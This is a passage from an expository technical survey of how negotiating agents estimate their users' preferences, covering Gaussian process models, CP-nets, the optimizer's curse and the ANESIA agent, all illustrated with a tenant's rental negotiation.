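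The tenant's five contracts give ten pairs. If all the scores start at zero, every pair has the same influence on the first step, so a value's score rises when contracts containing it win comparisons and falls when they lose. The changes are proportional to +6 for a rent of 900, −4 for 1000, −2 for 1100, +2 for 12 months and −2 for 24 months. The scores for the dates don't change. This first step is a form of counting and makes a similar mistake, since it scores 1100 above 1000 and so puts the fourth contract ahead of the third. Later steps give more influence to pairs that are still ordered wrongly, and with enough small steps the method reproduces the tenant's whole order.

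The six-month lease never appears in the ranking, so its score stays at zero however long the agent runs the method, while the score for 24 months stays below zero. The agent therefore estimates that the tenant prefers six months to 24, unless the programmer builds in the order of values within each issue.

There is also no best answer when a perfect fit exists, because doubling all the scores widens every gap and lowers the loss. The scores can grow for ever, so the programmer has to stop early or penalise large scores, and then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The starting point and the stopping rule therefore affect the final utilities.

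Like the linear program of Tsimpoukis and colleagues, gradient descent can use any collection of pairs, even if they don't form a single list or come from a random sample.

The competition doesn't show which of these estimators is best, because the agents also differed in how they bid and accepted offers. AgentGG came first and SAGA third for their own users' utility, while winkyAgent came first for the product of both sides' utilities. Among the other entrants, Bagga and colleagues associate KakeSoba with tabu search, FSEGA2019 with a Bayesian approach and AgentGP with a Gaussian process, but they don't say whether these techniques modelled the user or the opponent. Tsimpoukis and colleagues did compare two estimators on the same rankings, but they tested their linear program only against a weak counting rule.

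### A Gaussian process over bids

The methods so far each return one utility function. Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag (2019), in *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, keep a probability distribution over functions and update it after each answer. The distribution is a Gaussian process, in which the user's liking for each bid *x* is an unknown number G(x) and all these numbers jointly follow a normal distribution. The agent stores a mean μ(x) for each bid and a covariance k(x, z) for each pair. A high covariance means that if the user turns out to like *x*, she will probably like *z* too.

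The Gaussian process can represent an additive utility function but doesn't have to assume one. In the additive case, if the tenant's eight weighted scores were independent normal quantities, the covariance between two contracts' utilities would be the sum of the variances of the scores they share. *Preference Learning in Automated Negotiation Using Gaussian Uncertainty Models* (2019), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, gives this generality as a main reason for choosing the method. It also argues for asking the user to compare two bids, because people's comparisons are more consistent over time than the absolute values they give.

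Suppose the agent asks the user to compare *u* and *v*. Let M be the difference in means, μ(v) − μ(u), and V the variance of G(v) − G(u). The agent predicts her answer with

- P(she prefers v) = Φ((M − δ) / √(V + ς²))
- P(she prefers u) = Φ((−M − δ) / √(V + ς²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The parameter ς stands for noise in her answers, and δ for how close two bids must be before she has no preference. The remaining probability is that of a tie. Earlier Gaussian process models of preferences assumed that the user could always choose, and the allowance for ties is one of the additions that Leahu and colleagues made.

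After a strict preference, the exact distribution is no longer normal. The agent uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the exact distribution with a normal one that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The new means are

μ̄(x) = μ(x) + B · (k(x, v) − k(x, u)).

B is positive if she preferred *v* and negative if she preferred *u*, and its magnitude is greater when her answer was unexpected. Each bid's mean therefore shifts according to how much more closely the bid resembles *v* than *u*. After a tie, B = −M/(ς² + V), which draws the means of *u* and *v* together. A similar formula reduces the variances.

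### Turning preferences into ranks

G is not yet a utility. The user's answers are purely ordinal, so the scale of G comes entirely from the prior. Leahu and colleagues therefore define the utility of a bid by its rank:

U(x) = the number of bids *z* with G(z) ≤ G(x).

The worst bid has utility 1 and the best of *N* bids has utility *N*. Since G is uncertain, so is U. The expected value of U(x) is the sum, over all bids *z*, of the probability that G(z) ≤ G(x). The agent can calculate these probabilities from the means and covariances. If the agent learned the user's complete order, the ranks would be certain and the prior would no longer matter.

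Their experiment used ten items, numbered 0 to 9 along a line like colours in a spectrum. Each item had a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Its covariance was 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1 with items one, two or three places away, and 0 with items further away. The table shows the effect of one answer, that the user prefers item 7 to item 0, when ς is 1 and δ is 0.

| Item | Expected utility before | Expected utility after | User's true utility |
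| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 |

The agent correctly moves items 0 and 7 apart. It also lowers item 3 because it is close to item 0, and raises item 9 because it is close to item 7. Both of these changes are wrong, since item 3 is the user's second favourite and item 9 is one of her least favourite. More answers would correct them, but each answer takes the user some effort.

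Using ranks has a drawback that more answers can't remove. If the counter-offer in the earlier last-turn decision is changed to 900, 6 months, 1 March (0.65), refusing is worth 0.575, so the agent should accept the landlord's offer of 0.59. If the agent uses ranks instead of utilities, counting no agreement as a nineteenth outcome, then no agreement has rank 10, the landlord's offer 12 and the counter-offer 15. Refusing is now worth 12.5, so the agent refuses. It makes the wrong choice even though it has the tenant's complete order, because ranks make every step between neighbouring outcomes the same size.

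### Questions and offers in one decision process

Leahu and colleagues place this model in a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a sequence of decisions in which each action leads, with some probability, to a new state. A state here consists of the offer *y* on the table, the agent's belief μ about the user and its belief η about the opponent. The agent has three kinds of action:

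- Accepting *y* ends the negotiation, with an expected reward of E[U(y)].
- Asking the user to compare two bids changes μ and leaves the negotiation where it was.
- Proposing *x* either ends in agreement or brings a counter-offer *z*. The agent then infers that the opponent prefers *z* to *x* and updates η with the same formulas it uses for the user.

The opponent's probability of accepting a bid *x* is proportional to its rank in his own preference order. The argument is that an opponent who knows nothing about how the talks will go can treat the eventual agreement as a random draw from all outcomes, so the higher *x* ranks for him, the smaller his chance of getting something better. The agent assumes that its beliefs about utility and acceptance are independent, so the immediate expected reward of proposing *x* is the expected utility of *x* multiplied by its expected acceptance probability.

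Each question multiplies the final reward by a factor γ of at most 1, so with γ = 0.97 each question reduces the reward by 3%. A full solution would plan every future question and offer. Leahu and colleagues instead use a myopic rule, under which the agent considers only one question and the best offer or acceptance after it, and ignores the opponent's future moves except for the chance that he accepts.

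In the experiment, the agent started with item 0 as its outside option and no information about either side's preferences. The simulated user's favourite was item 7 and the opponent's was item 5. A second agent used the same Gaussian process but asked random questions, decided at random when to stop, and then made the best immediate offer under its resulting belief.

| Cost of a question | Myopic agent: utility | Questions | Random agent: utility | Questions |
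| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 6.54 | 1.82 | 3.97 | 4.39 |
| 1.5% | 6.98 | 4.60 | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| Nothing | 7.66 | 10.03 | 4.80 | 4.10 |

The utilities are averages over 100 simulations for the myopic agent and 400 for the random one, after subtracting the cost of questions. An agent that knew both sides' preferences and used the same bargaining rule would obtain 8. When questions were free, the myopic agent came close to this after about ten of the 45 possible comparisons. At a cost of 1.5%, the two agents asked almost the same number of questions on average, but the myopic agent still did much better.

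This experiment is good evidence for selecting questions and deciding when to stop. It doesn't show that a Gaussian process estimates utilities better than counting or a linear program, because both agents used the same process. It also tested only one pair of preference orders, and the true utilities were themselves ranks, so assuming equal steps could not hurt the agent. The prior assumes that neighbouring items have similar utilities, which suits ten items on a line but may not suit rental contracts, which have three issues and no obvious arrangement along a line.

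A more recent paper, *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026), tests Bayesian estimation of the other parties' preferences. In a simulated negotiation among six parties over a sports facility, it compares a structured Bayesian estimate with numbers that a language model infers directly. The agents don't have to work out their own users' preferences.

### One estimate or a distribution

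An agent that chooses offers by expected expected utility uses only the mean utility of each bid, so a single utility function equal to those means would lead to the same bids as the full distribution. In the example with swapped weights, either would lead the agent to sign the six-month contract at 1000, because the contract's mean utility is above the tenant's reservation value, even though its true utility is below it.

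The distribution shows that the contract has an even chance of being worse than no agreement. The agent can also use it to work out how likely each answer to a question is and what it would do after each one. An agent that relies on a single utility function predicts every answer with certainty, so it sees no benefit in asking.

This extra information takes a lot of computation. Leahu and colleagues note that the work of calculating expected utilities grows with the square of the number of bids, and that the agent has to repeat it after every answer. The agent also has to repeat it for every possible answer it considers before asking. The smaller energy domain in the study by Tsimpoukis and colleagues has 147 bids, which form 10,731 pairs with three possible answers each. To evaluate all of them with the plain formula, the agent would have to calculate about 700 million normal probabilities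 each time it decides whether to ask. By comparison, the firefly search scores about 4,000 candidate functions, once, before bargaining starts. Leahu and colleagues suggest parallel computing as a remedy. A normal distribution over additive scores would also be much smaller, with 17 scores in this domain instead of 147 bids, but it couldn't represent preferences that aren't additive.

Both approaches depend on assumptions made before the user answers anything. The Gaussian process states them explicitly as means and covariances, which a programmer can inspect and change. They are harder to see in a single estimate, because they are in the random starting population, the initial scores or the stopping rule. Leahu and colleagues warn that utilities the data can't fully determine may give inconsistent results under different subjective priors. The ranks they use avoid this problem once the whole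 order is known. After a handful of answers, though, most of the order is unknown, and the agent's values for bids the user has never compared still depend on the covariances.

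## Negotiating from qualitative statements with conditional preference networks

An agent can also store the user's wishes as she states them. The tenant who wants to lock in a low rent needs only four statements. She prefers a lower rent, an earlier start, a 24-month lease if the rent is 900, and a 12-month lease if the rent is higher. No additive utility function fits both statements about the lease. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, can represent all four statements without using numbers for how much she values anything.

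### The tenant's network

Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2004), in *CP-nets*, define the network as a directed graph with one node for each issue. An arrow runs from one issue to another if the user's preferences about the second depend on the first, which is then a parent of the second. Each node also has a conditional preference table, which orders the values of that issue for every combination of its parents' values. The tenant's network has a single arrow, from rent to lease, and these tables:

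| Issue | Condition | Order, best first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent | none | 900, 1000, 1100 |
| Lease | rent is 900 | 24 months, 12 months, 6 months |
| Lease | rent is 1000 or 1100 | 12 months, 24 months, 6 months |
| Move-in | none | 1 March, 1 April |

Each row holds "all else being equal". The last row means that the tenant prefers a March contract to an April contract with the same rent and lease, not that she prefers every March contract to every April one. In the same way, her order of leases may depend on the rent but not on the date. If *x* and *x′* are two leases, *y* and *y′* two dates and *z* a rent, then

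(x, y, z) is at least as good as (x′, y, z) exactly when (x, y′, z) is at least as good as (x′, y′, z).

The tables stay short only if each issue has few parents. With three parents of five values each, the user would have to give 125 separate orders for one issue.

### Which contracts the statements put in order

An improving flip changes one issue to a value that the user prefers, given the current values of its parents. Starting from a contract of 1100, 12 months and 1 April, the agent can lower the rent to 1000, then to 900, then extend the lease to 24 months, and finally move the date to March. Each contract is better than the one before, so the last is better than the first. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, if the network has no cycles, such a sequence exists exactly when the final contract ranks above the first in every complete ranking that fits the tables. If no sequence leads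 from either contract to the other, the two are incomparable.

The tenant's four statements order 96 of the 153 pairs of contracts and leave 57 unordered. If she preferred 12 months at every rent, the network would order only the 90 pairs in which one contract is at least as good on every issue. It orders six more because her preferred length depends on the rent, which allows new sequences of improvements. For example, the agent can improve a 12-month lease at 1000 to a 12-month lease at 900, and then to a 24-month lease at 900.

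One open pair is the six-month contract at 900 and the 12-month contract at 1000, both from March. The tenant has not said how she would weigh a lower rent against a better lease, so her statements don't determine which contract she prefers.

A network can also commit the user to a trade-off she never considered. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, white wine with fish soup, and red wine with vegetable soup. Only one ranking of the four dinners fits these statements, and it puts fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with red wine. The soup preference outweighs the wine preference only because soup is the parent in the network. A diner who mainly wants the wine to match would disagree with this ranking, but her choice of soup then also depends on the wine, so her network has a cycle. Networks with cycles can be inconsistent, because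 a series of improvements can lead back to the starting point, and most work on conditional preference networks excludes them.

### How hard it is to compare two contracts

The agent can easily find the best contract by going through the issues from parents to children and picking the best value of each. If the landlord insists on a rent of 1000, the same procedure gives the best contract at that rent, which is 12 months from 1 March. The agent can also quickly rank all the contracts without contradicting the tables, although the order of incomparable contracts is arbitrary.

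Deciding whether one given contract certainly beats another can be much harder, because an issue may have to change back and forth while its parents change. For issues with two values each, Boutilier and colleagues show that this takes at most quadratic time in the number of issues if the arrows form a tree, and *Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (2013) gives a linear-time method. If an issue can have several parents, the problem is NP-complete even when at most one directed path connects any two issues, so no known method is fast in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) proves that the problem is PSPACE-complete once cycles are allowed, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still. For issues with more than two values, such as the three rents, *Complexity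 Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) describes the question as open.

These results describe the worst case. An agent with eighteen contracts can graph all the flips between them, but for ten issues with five values each, the graph would have 9,765,625 nodes. An agent that needs the full order must consider every contract, even if the user's description is short.

### From a partial order to scores

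Nearly all bargaining strategies need a utility for every bid. *Heuristics for using CP-nets in utility-based negotiation without knowing utilities* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2014) therefore converts a CP-net's partial order of bids into scores between 0 and 1, which an ordinary strategy can then use.

Their simplest method scores a contract by its depth, the number of flips in the longest improving sequence that reaches it from the worst contract. The tenant's worst contract is 1100 for 6 months from 1 April, and her best has depth 6. The contract at 1000 for 12 months from March has depth 4, so its score is 4/6, or 0.67. These scores never contradict the network, because if contract *b* beats contract *a*, the agent can extend the longest sequence ending at *a* until it reaches *b*, so *b* has the greater depth.

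A second method, depth level, ranks contracts in the same order but spaces the scores differently. A contract's score is the share of all contracts at its depth or below. A third method adds up the depths of all the contracts better than a given one, divides by the same sum for the worst contract, and subtracts the result from 1.

An earlier paper by the same five researchers, *Heuristic-Based Approaches for CP-Nets in Negotiation* (2013), uses the Borda count, a voting rule. The agent lists every complete ranking that fits the network, treats each as a ballot, and gives each contract points for its position, starting from 0 for last place. The tenant's nine March contracts have 21 such rankings. The last column of the table gives each contract's average points over these rankings, while the other columns are based on all eighteen contracts.

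| Contract, from 1 March | Depth score | Depth-level score | Better-contracts score | Borda points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 900, 24 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| 900, 12 months | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 7.0 |
| 1000, 12 months | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 5.8 |
| 900, 6 months | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| 1000, 24 months | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 4.0 |
| 1100, 12 months | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 3.7 |
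| 1000, 6 months | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| 1100, 24 months | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.6 |
| 1100, 6 months | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.0 |

The Borda count separates contracts that tie on depth, but the number of rankings soon becomes unmanageable. The 2013 method therefore splits the contracts into groups of at most ten, applies the count within each group and ranks the groups one above another.

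The later paper adds three more methods. One assigns random scores that respect the network, and another averages several of the other methods. The third adapts PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages, so that a contract scores highly if improving flips lead to it from other high-scoring contracts. In a holiday example with eighteen outcomes, the PageRank method gave the second-best holiday a score of only 0.46, so an agent that refused anything below 0.6 would have accepted only the best holiday. The researchers therefore grouped the scores and spread them out, which raised the second-best holiday's score to 0.75.

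### Results against agents that knew the utilities

The 2013 experiment used a flat-rental domain with three neighbourhoods, three price levels and parking or no parking, which also makes eighteen possible contracts. The researchers tested three networks, each with four utility functions consistent with it, representing four users who would make the same statements. Each user's agent negotiated with 50 opponents. The table shows the average utility for each network over its 200 negotiations, calculated from the reported totals.

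| Conditions in the network | Depth | Borda | True utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| One | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Two | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With two conditions, the Borda agent did at least as well as the agent with the true utilities in 98.5% of negotiations, and it got a very slightly better deal on average. This is possible because both agents followed the same simple concession rule, which doesn't guarantee the best deal even when the utilities are right. The researchers recommend Borda for small domains and depth for large ones.

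In the main experiment of the later paper, ten students and staff from two universities described their preferences for holidays with six issues and 216 possible outcomes. Each person filled in a CP-net and then a UCP-net, which has the same structure but attaches a number to each entry in the tables. The utility of a holiday is the sum of its numbers, divided by the sum for the best holiday. The agent negotiated using the CP-net, and the researchers scored its deals with the UCP-net.

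The agent offered its highest-scoring holiday first and then worked down the list. It accepted any offer that scored at least as high as its own previous bid. The opponent made random offers whose utility to itself was above a threshold, which started at 0.6. Ten people, ten opponent profiles and ten repetitions gave 1,000 negotiations for each method.

| What the agent used | Average utility | At least as good a deal as with true utilities | Average rounds |
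| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True utilities | 0.97 | | 43 |
| Depth | 0.96 | 57.8% | 24 |
| Random scores that respect the network | 0.95 | 57.5% | 40 |
| Better contracts | 0.95 | 57.2% | 33 |
| PageRank | 0.95 | 53.9% | 39 |
| Average of several methods | 0.95 | 56.5% | 38 |
| Purely random scores | 0.82 | 2.9% | not reported |

The averages are less impressive than they look, because an agent that had no information about its user's preferences still reached 0.82. But depth closed about nine-tenths of the gap between that agent and the one with the true utilities. In a harder second test, which used parties instead of holidays and had 768 outcomes, the uninformed agent's averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.76, while depth stayed within about 0.02 of the agent with the true utilities.

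Random scores that respected the network did almost as well as depth, and slightly better in two of the three party cases. Most of the benefit therefore came from the user's statements, and how the agent ordered the contracts those statements left open mattered little. The results for individual people support this. The depth agent matched the true utilities in only 34 of 100 negotiations for the person whose network had the fewest flips between the worst holiday and the best, its lowest result, and in 89 for the person whose network had the most, its highest. Over all ten people, the rank correlation between the number of flips and the number of matches is about 0.86.

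Aydoğan and colleagues count depth's fewer rounds as an advantage. Depth gives many holidays the same score, so an offer more often ties with the agent's last bid, which is probably why the agent settles sooner. The experiment had no penalty for extra rounds, so a user might reasonably have preferred a slower agent that got a slightly better deal.

The researchers reported that participants were more comfortable filling in CP-nets than UCP-nets, but they did not measure the difference. This supports using qualitative statements but weakens the test, because the experiment treated the numbers that people found hard to give as their true preferences. The software also made participants revise any numbers that were inconsistent with the network. The smallest difference between two values of a parent issue had to be at least as large as the sum of the largest differences in all its child issues.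 The experiment therefore couldn't reveal cases in which a network misrepresents its user.

### How much to concede

The depth and depth-level methods produced identical results because the agent's strategy used only the ranking of the holidays. A strategy with a minimum acceptable utility would produce different results. If the tenant's agent kept her reservation value of 0.5, it would accept nine contracts using depth scores and fourteen using depth levels, although both sets of scores come from the same four statements.

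Nothing the tenant said supports either figure. Her tables compare contracts only with one another, not with renting elsewhere. This problem did not show up in the experiments because every negotiation ended in agreement, with the opponent giving in if the talks reached the 500th round.

The tenant can supply some of the missing information without using numbers. If she says she would refuse a six-month contract at 1000 from March, the agent can also refuse the three contracts that are certainly worse. If she would sign a 12-month contract at 1100 from April, seven better contracts are acceptable too. The agent can use such answers to decide where to stop conceding, but not whether to risk losing a good offer by holding out for a better one. That decision requires cardinal information, and the scores in the table would only be a guess at it.

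### Leaving some contracts incomparable

If someone else can make the final choice, an agent doesn't have to guess. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014), in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining*, argue that incomparable options are different from equally good ones. In their example, Bob wants piano lessons. Carl offers a class of five for 15 dollars or private lessons for 35, and Mary offers a class of three for 20 or private lessons for 40. Bob prefers Carl's private lessons to Carl's class, and Mary's class to her private lessons, but he can't yet choose between Carl's private lessons and Mary's class. If he were indifferent, he could toss a coin, but he would rather take a trial lesson with each teacher first.

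In the second example, Alice wants a program to find her a phone, but giving it a complete ranking would take about as much work as comparing the phones herself. The program could instead use a partial order to remove the clearly worse phones and show her a short list. She could then apply preferences she hadn't thought to state.

The paper's main contribution is a set of axioms for choices between lotteries when some options are incomparable. It drops the usual requirement that a person can compare any two options, and adds a rule against strict preferences between lotteries that have no basis in preferences between their prizes. Suppose two lotteries each give a first prize with probability α and a second prize otherwise. The rule allows a strict preference for one lottery only if at least one of its prizes is strictly better than at least one prize in the other. So if Bob can't compare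 Carl's private lessons with Mary's class, he shouldn't prefer a 70% chance of Carl's lessons and a 30% chance of Mary's class to the reverse.

Some conclusions of the standard theory still hold, such as that moving probability from a worse option to a better one always improves a lottery. But the axioms don't settle the tenant's choice between a sure contract and a gamble that yields either a better contract or no deal. An agent that follows them would have to leave that choice to her. This avoids relying on a made-up number, but she has to be available to choose.

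The paper contains no bargaining protocol or experiment, but its conclusion mentions a risk for anyone designing a protocol. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-best bid, which normally gives bidders no reason to misstate what they want. But the same three researchers and Clemente Galdi had earlier found that when preferences are partial, bidders can sometimes gain by overbidding.

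### When both sides have networks

If the landlord has a CP-net too, a procedure can search for a contract that suits both sides. Li, Vo and Kowalczyk worked on this problem around 2010. Aydoğan and colleagues attribute to Li's group a procedure in which each side ranks a set of candidate contracts by the longest sequence of flips between each candidate and that side's best contract. The procedure then picks the contract for which the larger of the two sides' ranks is smallest.

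Suppose the landlord unconditionally prefers a higher rent, a longer lease and an April start. If all eighteen contracts are candidates, the procedure picks 900, 24 months, 1 April. This is one flip from the tenant's best contract and two from the landlord's, while every other contract is at least three flips from one side's best. But the landlord gets the lowest rent, which counts as only two flips because there are only three rents. If he cares mostly about the rent, he is unlikely to consider this a fair compromise. The procedure needs no utilities, but it in effect treats every flip as an equal concession.

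AutoMed, a mediator program by Chalamish and Kraus (2007), reduces this problem by asking each side for a CP-net with a numerical weight for the importance of each issue. It ranks all the outcomes for both sides and suggests agreements that neither side could improve on without making the other worse off. Aydoğan and colleagues note that it is unclear how to apply the weights to issues with more than two values.

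### Constraints that the user can relax

A user can also state limits, such as a rent of at most 1000 and a lease of at least 12 months. Aydoğan and colleagues describe a negotiation model by Luo and others in which the buyer's agent sends such constraints to the seller instead of complete offers. If the seller can't meet them, it asks the buyer to relax one. The buyer's agent reveals as little as possible at each step.

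The constraints in this model have priorities and are fuzzy, which means they can be partly met. For example, a rent of 1020 could satisfy the tenant's limit to degree 0.8. The agent uses the priorities to decide which demand to give up first, whereas a CP-net gives no such order for two issues without an arrow between them. But the user has to supply the degrees and priorities, and she may find these as hard to judge as utilities.

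## Making and accepting offers with an estimate that may be wrong

Reaching no deal is worth 0.5 to the tenant. An agent that bargains with the rent-heavy function accepts the six-month contract at 900 from April, whose true value to the tenant is 0.45. It refuses the 12-month contract at 1100 from March, which is worth 0.55, and would also refuse a 24-month contract at 1000 from March, which is worth 0.61.

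The wrong estimate also affects what the agent proposes. If the landlord wants a high rent and a long lease and cares little about the date, he too would gain by switching from the six-month contract at 900 to the 12-month contract at 1100. But the agent estimates that this switch would leave the tenant 0.20 worse off.

### When the averages are enough

An agent that allows for error could keep both the true function and the rent-heavy one as candidates, each with probability one half. The expected expected utility of a plan π still depends only on the mean utility of each bid, because the agent gets the same total whether it averages over the candidates *u* last or first:

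Σ_u p(u) Σ_b P(b | π) u(b) = Σ_b P(b | π) Σ_u p(u) u(b)

This holds however much the candidates disagree. The agent should likewise accept an offer if the offer's mean utility is at least the value of the best plan for continuing. The result requires only that the opponent's responses don't depend on which candidate is true.

| Contract | True function | Rent-heavy function | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
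| 900, 6 months, April | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| 1100, 12 months, March | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.475 |

Using these averages, the agent still signs the first contract and refuses the second. Keeping two candidate functions doesn't help, because the agent gives the wrong one as much weight as the true one. It would decide both cases correctly if it gave the true function a probability above two thirds.

### When the spread matters too

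How much the candidate functions disagree about a bid matters if someone can act on better information before the deal is final. Suppose the tenant reads the contract and can still decline to sign. The six-month contract is then worth 0.60 if the rent-heavy function is right and 0.5 if it isn't, because she would decline. The average is 0.55 instead of 0.525. The 12-month contract rises from 0.475 to 0.525, so the agent should now bring her either one. In general, a bid that the user can veto is worth E[max(U(b), r)], where *r* is the reservation value, which favours bids the agent is unsure about. These bids get no such advantage if the agent instead compares each bid's mean utility with *r*.

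Asking the tenant before replying to the landlord has the same effect. An answer that identified her true utility function would raise the expected result by 0.025 for either contract, before subtracting the burden of asking. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) likewise values a question by how much its answer is expected to raise the highest mean utility.

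The spread also matters if the designer wants the agent to be cautious when its estimate is uncertain. A utility function elicited with gambles already includes the user's own dislike of risk, so the agent needn't allow for that again, but it might subtract one standard deviation from each mean to allow for error in the estimate. The standard deviation is 0.075 for both contracts, so they score 0.45 and 0.40. The agent refuses both, so the tenant avoids the bad contract but still loses the good one. Since the value of no deal is certain here, any such penalty makes the agent more likely to refuse a deal.

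### The optimizer's curse

An agent that picks the deal with the highest estimated value should expect that deal to be worth less than estimated, even if its estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain why in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The estimation error for any deal chosen in advance averages zero, but the deal with the highest estimate tends to be one the agent has overestimated.

If three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates of their values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With thirty such options, it would be about 2. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives this upward bias from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

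The bias shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported, because its simulation contained an error that Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The gap in the table is the distance between the true values of neighbouring options, in standard deviations of the estimates' error.

| Gap | Overestimate, as first published | Overestimate, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
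| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

A negotiating agent selects in this way whenever it proposes its highest-rated bids or accepts only offers above a threshold. The rent-heavy function underestimates the eighteen contracts overall, with an average of 0.45 against a true average of 0.50. But it overestimates the eight that the agent would accept, which average 0.725 against a true 0.715. The ten that the agent would refuse average 0.23 against a true 0.33.

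The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is Bayesian: the agent pulls each estimate towards what it expected before seeing the evidence. If true utilities have mean *m* and variance τ², and the errors have variance σ², the adjusted estimate in the normal case is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m).

If every bid has the same *m*, τ² and σ², the adjustment doesn't change their order, but it can change which bids exceed the reservation value, which the agent knows and doesn't adjust. With *m* = 0.45 and equal variances, the estimate for the six-month contract falls from 0.60 to 0.525, and the agent still signs it. The agent would refuse only if the error variance were more than twice τ². It still rejects the 12-month contract, because the adjustment only moves that estimate from 0.40 towards 0.45, which is below the reservation value.

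An agent that already uses mean utilities from a sound prior needs no further correction, because those means account for all the evidence that made one bid look best. A utility function from a linear program or a correlation search does not have this correction built in.

Finding a sound prior is harder. Chajewska and Koller (2013), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, estimate one from a database of other people's partly elicited utility functions. They assume that the population consists of several types, with normally distributed utilities within each type. For a user of a given type, their method finds the utility function that best balances closeness to her answers against closeness to the type's average. This function is also the posterior mean. The calculation can also give a covariance matrix, which measures confidence in the estimate, but they doubt it is always worth computing.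 A letting platform with thousands of past tenants could build such a prior, but an agent with one new user and no database would have to guess.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, adds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. An agent may therefore need one correction to choose a deal and another to tell the user how good it is.

### ANESIA: one estimate and a learned strategy

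ANESIA, the agent Bagga and colleagues built around their firefly search, estimates the user's utility function once, before bargaining begins. It doesn't consult the user again, and it uses the estimate as if it were correct.

A neural network sets a threshold utility below which the agent should neither propose nor accept a bid. Its inputs include the time, the opponent's best offer so far, and the average and spread of the opponent's offers. The network is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the estimated utility of an agreement or of the latest offer, and −1 otherwise. Errors in the user model therefore also affect what the network learns.

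The threshold is part of a strategy template, which divides the negotiation into phases and leaves open the length of each phase and the choice of tactics. Bagga and colleagues used another firefly search to look for the settings that gave the highest average utility against three agents from the 2019 competition. For this stage they assumed the user's true utility function was known.

In one acceptance strategy from this search, the agent uses the learned threshold and a fixed minimum for the first 40% of the negotiation time. After that, an offer must be at least as good as the agent's own next bid and also rank high among the opponent's offers so far. At first it must be about the best of those offers, but the requirement gradually loosens to the top 30%. For the last 5% of the time, the agent uses only the learned threshold.

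The matching bidding strategy concedes little at first and later looks for bids that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. It searches for them with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps bids no other bid beats on both sides' estimated utilities. TOPSIS, a ranking method, then weights each side's utility and picks the bid closest to an ideal point and furthest from a worst one. Under the printed formula, the weight on the user's own utility is 0.30 when 40% of the time has passed, falls to zero at 80% and is then negative until 90%, which is almost certainly unintended. In the final phase, the agent takes the opponent's last bid and changes the issue that matters least to the user.

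Bagga and colleagues first tested ANESIA against the three agents used in its training. They ran 1,440 sessions in three domains, with 10 or 20 ranked bids and a 60-second deadline.

| Agent | Utility per agreement | Utility over all sessions | Sessions with agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANESIA | 0.92 | 0.39 | 46% |
| AgentGG | 0.87 | 0.65 | 75% |
| KakeSoba | 0.88 | 0.71 | 81% |
| SAGA | 0.67 | 0.58 | 87% |

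Across all sessions, ANESIA gave users the lowest utility of the agents compared. The paper concludes that ANESIA outperforms the others, but for user utility this holds only when sessions that ended without a deal are excluded. Those sessions should count, because a user who sends an agent to find her a flat is also affected when it fails to reach a deal.

The second test had 23,040 sessions in eight domains, against eight agents that ANESIA had not negotiated with before. ANESIA again had the highest average utility when it reached agreement, 0.95, but it did so in only 51% of sessions. Its average across all sessions was 0.66, which tied for sixth among the nine agents. Six of its rivals had access to their users' true utilities, so the fairer comparison is with the two that didn't, AgentGP, which also averaged 0.66, and FSEGA2019, which averaged 0.74.

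Bagga and colleagues say that the agent became picky as its threshold rose. A version whose threshold network started from random settings instead of being pre-trained reached agreement in 80% of sessions and averaged 0.67. Pre-training thus seems to have led to better but fewer agreements, with no overall gain. None of the tests gave ANESIA the user's true function, so they can't show how much its estimation errors worsened its results.

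### Carrying the uncertainty into the bids

The same three researchers, Bagga, Paoletti and Stathis, then tried to make the bidding reflect how unsure the agent was. In *Pareto Bid Estimation for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation under User Preference Uncertainty* (2021), they keep the 100 best utility functions from the search instead of one. They represent each bid's utility as a triangular fuzzy number, which has a low, a most plausible and a high value. The most plausible value is the mean over the 100 functions, and the other two lie two standard deviations either side of it. With only the tenant's two candidate functions, the six-month contract's utility would be (0.375, 0.525, 0.675).

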